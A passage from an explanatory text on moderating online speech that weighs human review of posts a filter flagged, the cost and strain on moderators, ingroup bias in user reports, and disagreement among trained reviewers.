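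Devil's-advocate posts are therefore good candidates for human review, if the reviewers see more than the filter did. A person who sees only the 15 words about Pellwick can't identify the author's purpose either. The account's history may reveal that purpose, for example by showing last week's insult or the debating club's schedule.

Reviewing all 6,740 flagged roleplay messages at 30 seconds each would take 56 hours. Hartmann and colleagues also cite reports that outsourced moderators earn as little as $1.80 an hour and suffer severe mental health problems from the material. If only 200 of the messages were debate texts that the filter couldn't settle, reviewing just those would take less than two hours at the same pace, or ten hours if each took three minutes to read in context.

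Relying on users' reports would be cheaper but less fair. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) presents five studies across American divisions over party, vaccination, climate change and abortion, in which people's reports depended partly on which side they were on. Pellwick's residents may report the student's speech and overlook equally rude jokes about the next town. Trained reviewers may be less partial, but they won't always agree. The five people in the study by Zhang and colleagues agreed on authors' intentions only 71% of the time, so a forum that sends its debate posts to two reviewers also needs a rule for when they disagree.
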